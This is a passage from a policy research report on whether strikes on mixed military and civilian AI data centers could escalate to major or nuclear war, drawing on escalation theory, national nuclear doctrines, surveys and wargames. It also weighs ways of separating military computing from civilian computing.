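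"Misinterpreted warning" is a more direct mistake. China might destroy American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles could get past regional defenses. The United States could wrongly conclude that China was clearing the way for a nuclear attack on American territory.

In a "damage-limitation window," a government doesn't expect a nuclear attack soon but worries about whether it could limit the damage from a later one. American plans for limiting damage in a nuclear war depend on finding and destroying the enemy's mobile missiles, which requires working satellites and communications. If the United States were losing those systems, it might feel pressure to act while it could still find the missiles.

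Each side may believe that its own conduct is easy to understand. In *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), the Chinese specialists Tong Zhao and Li Bin discuss an American missile defense system in South Korea. Washington says the system is meant to stop North Korean missiles, but Chinese experts have concluded it is really aimed at China. If China attacked it during a war with the United States, Chinese leaders would consider the strike justified and expect no overreaction, but American leaders would probably find it extremely provocative.

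In May 2024, Ukraine apparently struck an entangled system, hitting two Russian early-warning radars at Armavir and Orsk. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, suggested that Ukraine might have hit Armavir because the radar could probably detect some of the American-supplied ballistic missiles Ukraine was firing. But the Armavir radar covered only a small part of the war zone, and Orsk was too far away to help Russian operations in Ukraine. Acton feared that Moscow might suspect Washington of ordering the attacks to prepare for a nuclear war. According to Liang (2024), in *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars*, American officials also worried that Russia would misinterpret the attacks, and officially told Ukraine of their concerns.

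Russia made no visible response at the time. The case shows that a victim doesn't always act on the worst interpretation, although, as Acton argued, one uneventful case can't show that there was no danger. It also reveals a limitation of the illustrative model, which assumes that the victim knows who is behind the attack. After a strike on an American data center in a third country, Washington might have to work out whether a local enemy had acted alone or on behalf of a larger power.

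### Where the comparison with data centers holds

A mixed-use data center is entangled much like an early-warning radar. The attacker may care about only one function, while the victim worries most about the other.

The damage-limitation window may be the closest parallel. A government that had lost half its AI computing power might fear that a rival's AI would be far ahead in a year, leaving it unable to defend itself. It might then decide to act while it still could, even if it did not expect another attack that week. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) describes a "use-them-or-lose-them" pressure, close to crisis instability, around military AI systems that are powerful but vulnerable.

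According to a Carnegie Endowment summary of Acton's work (2018), a government could mistake cyber espionage on its early-warning systems for a destructive attack. An AI developer that found foreign code in its training cluster would have the same trouble telling whether the intruder wanted to copy the model or ruin it. Espionage and sabotage are separate steps on the escalation ladder proposed for MAIM, but the developer might not know which step its rival had reached.

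Acton's simplest remedy is for military and civilian leaders to learn, before any war, that an enemy may attack dual-use systems for conventional reasons. This would probably apply to AI data centers too. In the illustrative model, it would lower the victim's starting suspicion, which matters a great deal when the choice of target is such weak evidence of the attacker's aims.

### Where it breaks down

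The clearest difference is how much time the victim has to decide. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a government that has lost its early-warning system may think it has only minutes. Losing a data center rarely creates such a deadline. The victim's nuclear forces would normally still be intact, and its leaders could spend days gathering evidence, unless the site had been running something like air defense or nuclear communications.

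Governments also know much more about each other's radars than about each other's data centers. They understand what an early-warning radar is for, and some nuclear powers have said publicly how they might respond to an attack on one. By contrast, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) finds that states' red lines on AI are unclear. This uncertainty could encourage an attacker that expects a mild response or deter one that fears a harsh response. But a data center is usually easier to replace than an early-warning radar, because at least some of its work can move to other sites.

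The most important difference may be that correctly understanding the attacker's motive would help the victim less after an attack on a mixed-use campus. If Russia had somehow known that Ukraine hit Armavir only to help conventional missiles get through, it would have lost most of its reason to fear a nuclear attack. A government that lost a mixed-use campus might still have millions of people without working bank cards, even if it were fully convinced that the attacker wanted only to stop a training run.

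The victim's leaders might retaliate for the harm itself, whatever the attacker had intended. In late 1964, Syrian artillery, which had often shelled Israeli military outposts, fired on civilians, and Israel replied with aircraft instead of the usual ground fire. Schelling had heard that an important reason was the view that a serious departure from the Syrian routine deserved an equally serious departure from the Israeli one. The illustrative model leaves this motive out, because its victim cares only about what type of attacker it faces. If the victim also responds to the harm, an attacker with limited aims that hits a mixed-use campus has even more reason to expect broad retaliation, and explaining its aims afterward would help it less.

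## Would an attack on data centers cross a threshold for major or nuclear retaliation?

A strike on a data center leads to a larger war only if the attacking government decides that the strike is worth the risk and the targeted government decides to respond with something much more severe. Each decision has its own threshold, and mixed military and civilian use can raise or lower either one.

### The attacker's threshold and the victim's

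A state that is hesitant to attack a commercial data center has an excuse if the building contains military servers. Its leaders can claim to have hit a military target, as Iran and Russia did in 2026, and governments that want to stay out of the conflict can accept that explanation. The attacker may also expect to kill almost nobody. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a paper by three researchers from Los Alamos National Laboratory, suggests that conflict thresholds might fall if autonomous systems did most of the fighting and few people died. The same could be true of attacks on nearly empty buildings.

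Civilian customers give an attacker a reason not to strike a data center. A strike that cut off hospitals and bank cards would be harder to defend legally and might provoke retaliation the attacker couldn't withstand. A government willing to bomb a cloud region reserved for military use might therefore spare one that civilians also use.

The victim's threshold for major retaliation is just as hard to predict. Millions of angry customers would press their government to hit back hard, and generals who had lost computing power might agree. But if a company owned the data center, leaders could describe the attack as damage to commercial property, which they couldn't do after losing an air base, and respond with sanctions or covert sabotage.

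The attacker may misjudge how the victim will respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker gains 10 units from stopping a rival's AI program and loses 40 if the reply is severe. It should then expect a net gain from striking only if the chance of a severe reply is below 25 percent. An attacker that gives too much weight to its own military justification might put that chance at 15 percent and expect to gain 4 units. If the real chance is 40 percent, because the victim cares mainly about the loss of its payment system, the attacker should expect to lose 6 units. This mistake is less likely when the target is purely military or purely civilian.

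### Property and people on Kahn's ladder

In *On Escalation* (1965), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn arranged the stages of a crisis between two nuclear powers on a ladder of 44 rungs. He placed the "central sanctuary" threshold a little over halfway up. Above it, the two powers attack each other's homelands.

Kahn placed three kinds of "exemplary" attack, small strikes meant to show resolve, just above that threshold. He ranked attacks on military targets lowest, attacks on property (such as bridges and dams) next, and attacks on people highest. He placed a "slow-motion counter-property war" further up, in which the two sides take turns destroying each other's valuable installations until one gives in.

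| Kahn's rung | An attack on data centers that might fit |
|---|---|
| 27, exemplary attack on the military | A strike on a region reserved for the armed forces |
| 28, exemplary attacks on property | A strike on a training campus with no customers, after a warning to the staff |
| 29, exemplary attacks on the population | A strike on a cloud region that runs hospitals and water supplies |
| 33, slow-motion counter-property war | Two countries destroying each other's campuses one at a time |

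A strike on a mixed-use campus could fit any of the first three rows. The attacker would presumably place it on the lowest of those rungs, while the victim would have reason to place it on the highest. Kahn's separation of property from people works less well for computing than for bridges, because a strike on a data center can spare everyone in the building and still endanger patients in another city whose hospital depends on it.

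The ladder also needs adjusting because drones and conventional missiles can now reach targets in the homeland. Kahn generally had nuclear weapons in mind for such attacks, so he ranked them above the first use of nuclear weapons in a regional war. *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare* (Sugden, 2021) examines how the great powers might come to strike each other's homelands with conventional weapons, and how each views the other's "firebreak," the gap between conventional and nuclear war. A conventional strike on a data center in Virginia would be far less violent than anything on Kahn's upper rungs, but it would cross his sanctuary threshold, unlike Iran's strikes on Amazon's buildings in the Gulf.

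In the autumn of 2026, Russia and Ukraine came close to a slow-motion property war, using drones and conventional missiles instead of nuclear weapons. That exchange was fairly orderly, but governments can skip steps on the escalation ladder. According to the Los Alamos paper, hostile acts using AI, even ones well short of open combat, could turn a minor crisis directly into a major war.

### Which attacks do nuclear doctrines cover?

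The United States has published the most explicit list of non-nuclear attacks that might lead to a nuclear response. The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, issued under the first Trump administration, says the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances," which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks." Its examples included attacks on the civilian population or infrastructure of the United States, its allies or its partners, and attacks on American or allied nuclear forces or their command and warning systems.

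A data center that ran computer systems for a region's hospitals and also processed early-warning data could therefore qualify on two grounds, because destroying it would be an attack on both civilian infrastructure and a warning system. Such sites are probably rare, because classified military work runs on separate machines, though sometimes at the same location. An ordinary AI campus would qualify only as infrastructure.

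Even then, a president would have wide discretion. The Pentagon did not define how much damage counts as "significant" and said it wanted to keep some ambiguity about what would lead to a nuclear response. It also promised not to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none and comply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but reserved the right to adjust that promise as the technology for non-nuclear attacks develops.

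A commentary from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, called the added examples unprecedented. Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan defended them, saying "this clarification is stabilizing," according to *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018).

The Biden administration used vaguer language in its 2022 review, writing that nuclear weapons also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks" (quoted in The Blaze's *Pentagon changes postwar policy to allow nuclear strikes against non-nuclear threats*). "Narrow" suggests a higher threshold than in 2018, but a rival couldn't tell from that phrase whether the loss of a cloud region would meet it.

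It is unclear which version applies now. The Pentagon chose a less formal "nuclear strategy review" in 2026, so the 2022 document is still the last formal posture review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). In August, Under Secretary of Defense Elbridge Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, confirmed that declaratory policy would stay the same, according to Liang's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). But Colby had told senators in March that the policy from Trump's first term was "very good," according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. A foreign government could reasonably wonder whether the policy staying "the same" refers to the narrow range in the 2022 review or the list in the 2018 one.

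The strategy review may matter more than the wording. Colby wants limited nuclear options because a president whose only choices were catastrophic might refuse to use any of them. If smaller weapons make American threats more believable, they could also make a president slightly more willing to consider a nuclear reply to a non-nuclear attack. Correll argues that more tactical launchers would make adversaries less likely to consider using nuclear weapons. Liang notes that a 2022 report by Colby and a co-author recommended planning for limited nuclear strikes on China's defense industry as well as its troops. A planner might count an AI campus as part of that industry.

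Russia's 2024 doctrine, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), has a narrower clause that covers attacks on critically important state or military infrastructure only if the loss would disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A search engine's data center is very unlikely to qualify. A separate clause covers conventional aggression that creates a "critical threat" to Russian sovereignty or territory, which is vague enough to include a very large campaign against the country's computing.

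Another clause in Russia's nuclear doctrine applies, whatever the target, when Russia has reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross its border. A hundred drones sent toward a data center might therefore come under the doctrine before Russian commanders knew where they were going. The doctrine also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both. These clauses set out when Russia may use nuclear weapons but do not commit it to using them. One of the doctrine's stated principles is to keep adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of any nuclear response.

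China has the simplest policy. In November 2025 it reaffirmed that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and its 2019 defense paper says this applies "at any time and under any circumstances." Taken literally, the pledge rules out nuclear retaliation for any conventional or cyber attack on a data center, however damaging. Foreign governments may doubt that China would keep the pledge if its nuclear command were attacked. The pledge also doesn't specify how strongly China would retaliate with conventional weapons. China's Rocket Force operates both conventional and nuclear missiles, so a country under attack might not know at first which kind was coming.

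France says it would use nuclear weapons to protect its "vital interests" from any state, whatever the form of the attack, but it refuses to define those interests. "Our red lines are not clear," President Emmanuel Macron said in March 2026. "They cannot be." The president would decide whether a French data center counted as a vital interest. French doctrine also allows a single nuclear warning strike.

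### Does the kind of weapon matter if the damage is the same?

An attacker could disable the same data center with malicious code or a missile. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin distinguish two theories about how people would respond. A "means-based" theory holds that the response depends on the type of attack, while an "effects-based" theory holds that it depends on the damage.

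Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Jacquelyn Schneider, then at the Naval War College, tested this with almost 1,100 Americans recruited online. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018) describes the experiment's nine scenarios, all involving an attack on an American power plant. The attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means, and the result was economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout.

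Support for retaliatory airstrikes varied with the means of attack. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent of respondents supported airstrikes after a cyberattack, 55 percent after a conventional attack and 62 percent after a nuclear one, according to the researchers' account in Good Authority. The researchers suggested that people might struggle to imagine a cyberattack on that scale, and that an attack without bombs or bullets might seem less frightening.

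These figures are rough. If the nine groups were equal in size, each had about 120 people, so the 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks is roughly twice its standard error. The 7-point gap between conventional and nuclear attacks could easily be chance. Kreps and Schneider also ran the survey before the 2018 posture review and before anyone had bombed a public cloud data center.

Other experiments show that damage matters too. In *Assessing the public's threshold for war over cybersecurity*, Kreps and Debak Das found that American deaths sharply increased support for airstrikes after a cyberattack. Leal and Musgrave found that people chose harsher retaliation as the harm grew, but not linearly. Billions of dollars in economic damage drew the same retaliation as several deaths, according to The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022). Whether the attacker had hit a business, a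 hospital or the military mattered less.

If that result holds for data centers, an attacker would gain less than it might hope from killing few people or claiming the site was military. A one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, well within the range of damage that respondents treated like a loss of life. They might also care little whether the servers inside were military. But Leal and Musgrave asked about cyberattacks, and people might respond differently to a missile strike. In another survey, Sukin and Seitz vary both the weapon and the target, with separate scenarios for conventional military, nuclear and civilian facilities. A site with both military and civilian uses would be a natural fourth scenario to add.

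Hedgecock and Sukin argue that covertness has the largest effect on support for retaliation, ahead of the weapon and the damage. By covertness they mean when the victim finds out and how certain it is about who attacked. Covert sabotage of a training run might therefore bring little public pressure to retaliate, at least until someone leaked the evidence.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which people who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as expected American troop deaths rose. Some who would be appalled by a nuclear strike that killed thousands of civilians might support it if the alternative was an attack that killed millions. The loss of a data center wouldn't normally present that choice, but it might if leaders persuaded the public that a rival was about to gain an AI weapon that could kill millions.

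### Officials and players in wargames

Leaders rather than ordinary citizens decide whether to retaliate, and people playing leaders in simulated crises have often been cautious about cyberattacks. Kreps and Schneider wrote that American decision-makers in crisis games were more likely to ignore a cyberattack than to answer it with force. In *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) concluded from simulations and surveys that cyber operations offer leaders an "offramp" from escalation.

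In *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, Booth and Reddie (2026) used a game called Tantalus to study whether threats change players' decisions. Each player secretly chose an action, then saw the other players' threats and could revise the choice before carrying it out. Over 394 games with 1,090 players, threats stopped planned cyberattacks about as often as planned conventional attacks. But players facing a possible cyberattack made threats far less often, as if resigned to it. Threats of cyber retaliation were also less effective than nuclear threats.

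The war game most relevant to a government worried about its nuclear forces is the one in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), which had 580 players. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer found that fear of cyber vulnerabilities in nuclear command did not push players into using nuclear weapons early. Players who were confident they could hack the enemy's command system were more dangerous, because they launched more aggressive counterforce campaigns. The result is somewhat reassuring about how a state would react to losing computing power, but less so about how an attacker would behave if it thought it had found a clean way to disable its rival.

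Restraint in games or in peacetime may not hold in a real confrontation. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations relieve pressure when relations are fairly stable, because they give leaders a nonlethal option, but can become destabilizing in an acute crisis. These experiments and games suggest that a cyberattack on an AI data center would provoke a milder response than a missile strike, but none of them centered on such a target, and they can't show how leaders would react if they thought the site would decide which country dominated the next decade.

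### Would the restraint of 2026 last?

Governments' responses to the 2026 attacks on data centers were mild compared with nuclear retaliation. Russia lost the use of data centers on its own territory that housed some of its best AI supercomputers, but it did not use nuclear weapons. Ukraine presented its strikes on Yandex as retaliation in kind, and the United States reportedly responded to Iran's attacks on Amazon by hitting a data center in Iran.

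Russia is the most useful example because it is a nuclear power and had threatened nuclear use throughout the war. But neither Russia nor the United States lost a leading AI site at home.

A surprise attack on such a site in peacetime would be very different, since the victim might believe that the campus was its best chance of staying safe from a rival's AI. If the two sides were the United States and China, replying in kind would also be hard, because Colossus 2 has about 14 times the computing power of China's Horinger campus.

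If China destroyed Colossus 2 and the United States destroyed Horinger in return, each side would have lost one site, but China would have lost only about 7 percent as much computing power. To match its loss, the United States would need to destroy 14 sites like Horinger, and researchers found only two others likely to be as large. A reply that Washington considered equal could therefore look to Beijing like an attempt to wipe out China's AI industry. If the United States struck Horinger first and China destroyed Colossus 2 in reply, Washington would likewise consider the reply disproportionate.

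A serious attack on a leading AI site in a country's home territory seems quite likely to lead to major conventional retaliation. Nuclear retaliation for a single site seems very unlikely. The victim's nuclear forces would be intact, copies of its AI models would probably exist elsewhere, and a nuclear reply would put its own cities at risk over a building it could replace.

The risk would rise with the number of sites attacked. In the published model of strikes on AI computing, the longer delays required attacks on several dozen sites. Several dozen explosions across the United States would fit the phrase "extreme circumstances" far better than one would, and could look like the start of a general war. So the attacks most likely to set back a rival's AI program are also the most likely to cross its threshold for nuclear use.

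### Should the United States declare a policy?

The United States has no declared policy for deterring attacks on its AI systems, according to Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) in *AI Security Priorities*. They interviewed senior experts and held a workshop with 14 participants from industry, government and civil society. The participants ranked a national AI deterrence strategy as the most important of the priorities they considered, but it did not make their top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also accounts for how hard each task would be.

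Gekker and colleagues recommend a detailed internal policy, mostly classified, and a shorter, deliberately vaguer public statement. The internal policy would match hostile acts, such as stealing a model or sabotaging a data center, with proportionate responses. Their examples are economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, which fall far short of nuclear retaliation. They argue that preparing in advance would be safer than improvising after an attack, when the government would suffer the harm of escalation without having gained any deterrence.

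After Iran's March strikes on Amazon, Emily Harding of CSIS proposed that the United States treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the country. Under her proposal, Washington would not name the companies covered and would respond to the first test of the policy with "decisive force."

That policy might have made Iran more cautious. It would also have committed Washington to using decisive force over buildings in other countries, possibly including the one in Bahrain that Iran may not have been aiming at in March. An adversary that already sees an Amazon building as American territory would have taken the policy as official confirmation. China could adopt the same rule for Huawei's data centers abroad, and both governments would then have to defend private property in countries where they have no other reason to fight.

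The case for warning rivals against attacking data centers is fairly strong. Tantalus players who seldom made threats about cyberattacks were neglecting an effective tool, and Booth and Reddie point out that a threat can't deter anyone unless it is communicated. But a precise threat carries risks. If Washington named the ten campuses it would fight for, it would give rivals a list of its most valuable targets, a danger Gekker and colleagues acknowledge. It would also imply that it wouldn't fight for the others.

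Vague threats are easier to abandon than explicit ones. Survey evidence suggests that Americans punish a president who makes an explicit nuclear threat and then backs down, but not one whose threat was ambiguous. Ambiguity therefore gives a president more freedom to avoid a disaster, but an attacker who knows this has less reason to fear retaliation. Macron defended ambiguity on different grounds, arguing that a rigid guarantee to France's allies would lower the nuclear threshold.

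Some limits on attacking data centers would be much easier to define than others. "No attacks on our soil" meets Schelling's requirement that a limit be conspicuous, and a specific warning about systems that support nuclear command might too. A threshold based on the military share of a site's computing would not. A threshold based on harm to civilians, such as the loss of a national payment system for several days, would match what voters care about. But the victim would have to wait several days to find out whether the attack had crossed it, and the attacker would have to guess beforehand how well the banks' backups would work.

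## Can military and civilian computing be separated, and would that make war less likely?

A government that wanted to warn rivals away from civilian data centers would first have to say which ones were civilian. It could make that easier by moving military computing into separate buildings, putting large campuses far from cities, or letting rivals check what a site is running. Some of these measures reduce overlap in location, so an attack would endanger fewer people nearby, and others reduce overlap in function, so it would harm fewer people who depend on the site.

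### Reserved military facilities

The most direct way to stop the same machines from serving both military and civilian users is to give the armed forces their own. Classified American work already runs on separate machines, so the main systems left to move are the unclassified ones that share commercial data centers with other customers. The new machines would also need their own site, because a missile aimed at a military hall could easily wreck a commercial one next door.

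Construction may not be the main expense of separating military computing. Amazon's planned government regions would cost up to about $38 billion per gigawatt, close to the estimate for a commercial AI campus. The two figures may not cover the same equipment, but they don't suggest a large premium. Idle capacity probably costs more. A commercial operator can rent a machine to someone else when one customer stops using it, while a region reserved for the military has to keep enough capacity for a war and leave much of it unused in peacetime. Military customers may also get fewer services, as Microsoft's did in 2024.

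### Remote siting

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building large AI data centers away from cities, and American companies are already doing so for commercial reasons. According to the Modern War Institute, developers plan to put 67 percent of new US facilities in rural areas, where energy is cheaper.

Building data centers away from cities protects residents from blast, fire and debris. The benefit is smaller than it was for missile silos, because a conventional attack on a data center produces no fallout, but it would be very large if anyone used a nuclear weapon. Some of the new campuses will have their own power stations, so an attack would be less likely to cut off electricity to a nearby town.

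Building a data center in a remote place does not protect its distant users from the effects of an attack. A missile silo's location largely determined who would die in an attack on it, but a data center's customers can be anywhere because they connect by cable. The strike on Yandex's data center in the small town of Sasovo reportedly hurt nobody there, but it disrupted a bank and the national railway.

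Remote siting could indirectly reduce overlap by function. Brookings notes that training can happen almost anywhere, while inference works better close to its users. If companies put training in the desert and customer services near cities, they would separate the two without meaning to. But many are building campuses that do both, and rural communities don't always want data centers. Some American counties have stopped new construction over concerns such as electricity prices and water use.

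Moving data centers away from a likely battlefield can draw fighting to their new location. Taiwan is building AI data centers in the south of the island, away from crowded Taipei, where most analysts expect a Chinese invasion to concentrate. The Modern War Institute warns that the new sites could give China something worth seizing in the south as well.

Mehdi Paryavi, a UN adviser who founded the International Data Center Authority, a think tank, argues that remoteness is no longer enough to protect data centers. Kitson (2026), in *UN adviser says AI data centres now major military targets*, reports that Paryavi suggested bunkers, underground construction and missile defenses, and accepted that these might slow the growth of AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that a large underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the whole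 project could cost several hundred billion dollars, so the slowdown might be large. Brookings doubts that hardening would reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones.

Paryavi also wants Europe to concentrate its data centers in a few heavily guarded zones. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends spreading them out instead. Concentration makes guards and interceptors cheaper per building, but an enemy that got past them could destroy much of the continent's computing at once.

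### Military bases and nuclear sites

Data centers on government land can be guarded and kept away from populated areas. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Later that year the Air Force invited companies to lease land on five of its bases. Developers get space and often good power connections, and few people live nearby who might object or be hurt in an attack.

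But Savannah River also supplies tritium for American nuclear weapons, and Oak Ridge processes and stores enriched uranium for them. A rival that wanted only to stop a training run at either site would have to send missiles toward part of the nuclear weapons complex. American leaders watching those missiles approach could not tell which buildings would be hit. Even after the strike, they might wonder whether the data center had been the real target. Acton described the same entanglement for early-warning radars, but here the government would have created it by choosing the site.

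The danger might deter a rival from attacking. If the rival attacked anyway, Washington would be more likely to misread the attack than if the campus stood alone in the desert.

Putting a commercial campus on an ordinary military base creates a milder version of the problem. A rival might assume that a campus behind a military fence was doing military work, and its location could help an attacker argue that it was a lawful target. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that a government AI project in a desert compound would alarm China and be easy to see from space. A leased commercial campus on an air base might look much the same in satellite images.

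### Checking what a site is running

Inspections would reduce uncertainty about what the machines do without moving them. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of sabotage will give governments leverage to demand inspections. It compares these inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed foreign aircraft fly over their territory to show that they weren't hiding missile deployments.

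A human inspector reading a developer's code might learn commercial or military secrets, so Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest using an AI inspector instead. It would examine the code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was creating a dangerous new model. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. They also propose tamper-evident cameras to catch chip smuggling, but these can show only that the chips are still in the building.

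*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty based on such checks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracked AI chips, verified their use and limited how many calculations a training run could perform. According to the paper, the system would be technically sufficient today but would become less effective as AI methods improved.

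A single inspection would prove little, because an operator can switch inference chips to training overnight. The checks would have to be continuous, and both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspector. An inspector looking for dangerous training runs might also approve a site used to choose targets for an air force, and no air force would willingly let an enemy check for that. Inspections therefore suit a peacetime rival worried about superintelligence much better than an enemy already at war.

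Certifying some sites as civilian would also draw attention to the rest. If a rival's inspectors certified 90 campuses as serving only consumers, the rival could guess that the strategic work was done at the others.

### A digital emblem for hospitals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is developing a digital emblem, an electronic counterpart to the red cross on a hospital roof. D'Cunha and Vignati, two of its advisers, explain that it would mark certain medical and humanitarian systems so that armed forces could recognize them and spare them from cyber operations. The emblem would not give these systems new legal protection or block attacks.

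The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, is working out how the emblem should work. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) contains draft requirements under which an authorized organization, such as a hospital, would attach an emblem to a service's internet name. A military hacker who found the service would check for an emblem before doing anything to the service. The hospital must not be able to detect that check, because armed forces won't check if doing so reveals that they are planning an attack.

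The emblem could accommodate some overlap between military and civilian computing because it marks a service instead of a building. A hospital's records system could carry it even if a bank and a military contractor rented machines in the same hall. But only services that do protected work exclusively qualify, so neither the bank nor the cloud region as a whole could use it.

The emblem would offer much less protection against missiles. An internet name usually doesn't reveal which building holds the servers, and a missile that hit the contractor's machines would probably hit the hospital's too. The emblem might still help indirectly by showing attackers that protected services run somewhere in a cloud region, which could make it harder for them to claim that they could not have foreseen the harm.

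An emblem can also attract attackers, as Fainchtein and colleagues acknowledge, so they want hospitals to be able to remove it without a trace. The emblem will not be ready soon. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, lists January 2028 as the date for a technical report in *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*, and the ICRC expects governments will then have to write the emblem into law.

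### Lists of sites that neither side will attack

India and Pakistan signed an agreement on December 31, 1988, not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. It took effect on January 27, 1991, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026). The two governments have exchanged lists of the sites covered by the agreement every January 1 since 1992. The 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

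According to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, the pact covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and other places with nuclear fuel or large amounts of radioactive material. Each country lists the latitude and longitude of its facilities but need not describe what happens there. The agreement includes no means of enforcement, and each country has doubted that the other's list is complete.

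A similar agreement for data centers could avoid the hardest problem in this subject, which is proving that a site is civilian. The original agreement avoids it by defining a site by what it contains. Two countries could likewise list every data center above a certain size, whatever it runs. That would be closer to Schelling's "no gas" than to "some gas." Listing the sites would reveal little, since outsiders can already find most of the largest campuses.

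It is hard to say how much the original India-Pakistan non-attack agreement has achieved. In May 2025, the two countries struck each other's territory with aircraft and drones, but neither harmed a nuclear facility, and NTI's *Risky Business* credits the agreement. The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) calls it the only instrument between them that they have unfailingly implemented. But the Stimson Center's *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility “Non-Attack” Agreement* suggests that the exchange of facility lists has become so routine that it means little in practice.

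India and Pakistan also have strong reasons apart from their agreement to leave reactors alone. Radioactive dust could blow back across the border, and an attack might start a nuclear war. An attacker would have much less to fear from a burning data center, so sparing it would depend more on the promise itself. India has repeatedly proposed extending the agreement to civilian and economic targets, which would presumably include data centers, but Pakistan has refused each time.

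A list that ignored what sites were running would also encourage armed forces to move their computing to the listed campuses, because it would be safest there. The agreement could exclude military work from those campuses, but then someone would have to check that none was being done there.

A non-attack agreement between the United States and China would also end the threat on which MAIM depends. Mazarr, who wants the two countries to exchange such promises, would welcome that. China might not, because it would give up its main way of stopping an American project while it was still behind.

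### Moving the campus's military work

The illustrative one-gigawatt campus devotes 50 megawatts to military work. Suppose its operator moves that work to a site reserved for military use and uses the freed space for commercial inference. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the new site would cost about $2 billion, slightly less than the Pentagon may spend each year on its next cloud contract.

| | Before the move | After the move |
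|---|---|---|
| Military share, by the owner's count | 5 percent | None |
| Military share, if a rival counts training | 40 percent | 35 percent |
| Training | 350 megawatts | 350 megawatts |
| Business cloud, including payments | 100 megawatts | 100 megawatts |
| Grounds for a lawful attack in wartime | Current military use, if it matters enough | Only good evidence of future military use |

An enemy at war that wanted only to disrupt the armed forces would now have a better target in the reserved site, and hitting it would leave the payment system running. The victim would also find the attack easier to understand. Suppose that half of the limited attackers in the earlier model of the victim's guess wanted to stop the military work and half wanted to stop the training. After the move, 280 limited attackers and 30 coercing ones would strike the reserved site, so the victim would estimate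 the chance of coercion at about 10 percent.

The campus itself would be no safer from a government that feared the training run, because all the training would still be there and the operator could still expand it overnight. An attack on the campus would also look more hostile than before, even if the attacker wanted only to stop the training. The number of limited attackers who would strike it would fall to 280, compared with 210 coercing ones, so the victim's suspicion of coercion would rise from 27 to 43 percent.

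The operator could also give training its own site. A strike there would cut off few customers at first. But if the government requisitioned the 550 megawatts of inference chips left at the old campus, they could roughly replace the 350 megawatts lost. An attacker seeking a long delay would therefore still have a reason to destroy both sites. Installing chips useful only for inference at the old campus would weaken that reason, but the developer could no longer shift work between the two sites.

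### Would separation invite attacks?

Separation protects civilians when an attack happens, but it may make an attack more likely. A leader who would hesitate to cut off a country's hospitals and card payments might approve a strike on an isolated building full of military servers, expecting fewer legal objections and milder retaliation. Critics of McNamara's plan to spare cities similarly complained that it could make nuclear war more likely.

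The disagreement depends on how much more likely separation makes a strike, and how likely that strike is to start a wider war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strike on a mixed campus does 100 units of direct harm and has a 30 percent chance of starting a war that does 1,000 more. Its expected harm is 400. If a strike on a separate military site does 20 units of direct harm and has a 10 percent chance of starting the same war, its expected harm is 120. Separation is then worthwhile unless it makes a strike more than about 3.3 times as likely. If the strike on the military site instead had a 25 percent chance of starting the war, its expected harm would be 270, and the threshold would fall to about 1.5 times.

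Nobody knows how much separating military from civilian computing would change the chance of a strike. Skeptics of separation are right only if it would change that chance a lot, or if victims would react to losing a military site almost as strongly as to losing a civilian one.

Mixing military and civilian computing protects military servers by putting bank customers and hospital patients at risk, and most of them don't know that the services they use share a building with the armed forces. It offers no protection against an attacker that wants to hurt the economy, because the presence of civilian users gives that attacker a reason to strike.

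The attacks of 2026 are evidence against the idea that mixing military and civilian computing deters attacks. Iran, Russia and Ukraine all hit sites with obvious civilian uses, and Ukraine kept attacking Yandex after the first strike disrupted services across Russia. The evidence is incomplete, though, because attacks that a government considered and rejected don't appear in the news. All three countries were also already at war, and the prospect of more civilian harm probably deters governments less in wartime than in peacetime.

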